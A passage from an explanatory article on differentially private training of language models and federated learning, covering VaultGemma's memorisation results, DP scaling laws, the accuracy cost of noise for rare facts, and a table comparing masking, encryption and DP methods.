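| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | no figure |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is roughly five years behind non-private training. But when they gave their privately trained model, VaultGemma, the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never produced the next 50, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did.

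The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Someone whose writing fills ten sequences gets at best $\varepsilon = 20$, and repeated copies of a document also count separately. The guarantee for Google's keyboard models, by contrast, covers everything on a device.

Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in its training data, so noise may not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training mixture as VaultGemma but twice as many parameters. The researchers asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On scientific subjects, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims matched, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2 and 39.1 percent for GPT-2. GPT-2 was released before those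 articles were written, so VaultGemma seems to have gained very little from training on them. On AI products, 43.2 percent of VaultGemma's claims matched, well above GPT-2's 27.7 percent but below Gemma 2's 49.4 percent.

### Why noise is cheap in a crowd

With a clipping limit of 1, DP training averages a batch of $B$ gradients $g_i$ as follows:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}(g_i) \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{B}\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

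In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call $\sigma/B$ the noise-batch ratio and find that it is a better predictor than $\sigma$ of how well a model learns. The average gradient has a length of at most 1 however many people contribute, while the noise is inversely proportional to $B$.

In a model with a million parameters and $\sigma = 5$, adding noise of $5/B$ to each parameter gives a total noise length of about $5{,}000/B$. With four contributions, the noise has length 1,250, far longer than an average of length 1. With 10,000 contributions, its length is 0.5, which training can tolerate. This is why Google's keyboard models lost so little accuracy to noise, while a handful of hospitals can hardly use DP unless they settle for hiding single patients, so that $B$ counts patients.

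The length of the noise vector also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which favours small models. McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT with 4.5 to 778 million parameters under 18 noise levels, and worked out how best to use a given amount of computation. For $10^{22}$ operations, the best model had about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without it. The usual advice without DP is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 when $\varepsilon$ is between 1 and 10.

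VaultGemma fits this pattern. Its training ran for 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences, and processed some 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. Noise therefore also increases computing time, because developers use larger batches to recover accuracy. Sinha and colleagues used 2,048 of Google's AI chips to train a model that would be considered tiny if it had been trained without DP.

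More computation alone cannot remove the accuracy loss. If the number of people stays fixed, a larger batch draws each of them more often, and $\sigma$ has to rise to keep the same privacy budget. With 100 million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, McKenna and colleagues found almost no improvement beyond $10^{20}$ operations, at which point the best model had 114 million parameters. To train a billion-parameter model well, they suggest data from a billion people, a privacy budget of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. These figures are extrapolations, since the team used batches of 1,024 and calculated how much less noise larger batches would have needed. Their models also filled in missing words instead of writing text. Still, a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1 percent.

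Noise affects training even under a very loose privacy budget. At $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, the best split of computing between model and data was still closer to the best split at $\varepsilon = 1$ than to the one for training without noise. McKenna and colleagues note that such a budget gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, though other researchers have found that it may still prevent reconstruction.

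### Why rare cases pay more

Training on more records helps the model learn only the patterns those records share. If $k$ records show the same unusual pattern, clipping limits their combined contribution to the sum to $k$ times the clipping limit, while the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times that limit, however many records are in the sum. With $\sigma = 5$, a disease with 5,000 cases stands out clearly from the noise in a single step, but a disease with two cases does not. Repeated training steps help, but the privacy budget limits the total gain. No algorithm can fully avoid this problem, because a model that reliably learned something from one record would reveal that the record was in the training data.

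Ramesh and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over data in which each fact occurred between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, one occurrence per pass was enough for the model to learn a fact. At $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or less it learned none of the facts, even those that occurred 900 times over the full training. Each frequency had only five facts, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

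Starting from a pretrained model preserves what it has already learned but does not solve the problem for new material. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 articles, including 124 on AI subjects that were mostly newer than its original data. Without DP, 37.7 percent of its claims on those subjects were correct. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the figure was 31.6 percent, no better than the 32.9 percent it scored before fine-tuning. The models trained with DP wrote false statements about material they had failed to learn, which would be worse in a discharge summary than leaving it out.

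Exact sums avoid this loss of accuracy, which is the best argument for using them at a hospital with rare cases. But they also expose that hospital's patients more than patients at other hospitals.

### What the comparisons leave out

Only noise protects people from anyone who examines the finished model, yet many studies present encryption and noise as alternatives that serve the same purpose. The encrypted and unprotected models in Sweden were equally accurate because they were practically the same model. A fairer comparison would measure how much accuracy a federation loses when it adds noise to sums that it already masks.

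Few researchers ask this question, because in their DP baselines each client usually adds all the noise it needs by itself. In *LaDP-FL*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2026) work entirely within this local model and try to reduce the accuracy lost to noise. Each client estimates how much private information each layer of its network contains and adds noise accordingly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report 46 percent less noise and 103 percent higher accuracy than existing methods.

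The 103 percent gain is an average over five competing methods, and gains over the weakest ones account for most of it. The gain over uniform noise was 236 percent, which is possible only if the model often got less than a third of its answers right with uniform noise. The gains over the two recent methods tested at the same privacy budget were 25 and 6 percent. These gains are all relative, so a rise in accuracy from 50 to 53 percent would count as 6 percent.

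Li and colleagues' set-up has a more basic problem. It assumes that the server is fully trusted and only other clients are curious, but a trusted server could add the noise once, to the sum. With 100 clients, the result would then contain a tenth as much noise as with local DP, a far larger reduction than 46 percent. The clients also send layers with small weights without any noise, which normally breaks the DP guarantee.

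A study can also overstate how much computation encryption needs if it packs its ciphertexts badly. None of the same-task studies above include masking, which usually needs less computation than homomorphic encryption.

The table below shows what each method achieved and how much accuracy it lost or computation it added. The figures come from different tasks, models and years, so the rows do not form a ranking.

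| Method | Guarantee proved | Who is kept out | Accuracy loss | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks (2017) | Server learns only the sum | Server with fewer than $t$ accomplices | Rounding only | 1.73 times the raw traffic with 1,024 clients and a million entries |
| Willow | Server learns only the sum | Server, if most of the committee is honest | Rounding only | 494 KB upload for 100,000 entries, up to 1.8 s per client for the proof |
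| Full CKKS encryption | Server learns nothing from the updates | Server, if no client shares the key | None measurable in Sweden | 30% more computation on heart recordings split by patient |
| MaskCrypt, 20% encrypted | Covers the encrypted part only | Server, for that part | None expected, since the average stays the same | Up to 4.15 times less traffic than full encryption |
| InstaHide, 2 private and 2 public images | None | Nobody reliably | 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 | Under 5% more training time |
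| Local DP, Swedish neural network | $\varepsilon = 1$ stated, no total for 250 rounds | Server and readers of the model | AUC 0.680 to 0.657 | No reliable figure |
| DP added by the server, Gboard | $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2 per device | Readers of the model, but not the server | 0.39% fewer suggestions picked in US English | No figure |
| Distributed DP, Smart Text Selection | $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds | Server and readers, but only weakly by the formal bound | None compared with central DP | 12 bits per parameter |
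| DP in secure hardware, Gboard | $\rho = 0.215$ per device | Readers, and the operator while the hardware holds | None compared with the earlier DP model | Three weeks of training instead of two months |
| VaultGemma | $\varepsilon = 2$ per 1,024-token sequence | Readers of the model | About 20 points on ARC-Easy against Gemma 3 1B | About 53 trillion tokens on 2,048 chips |
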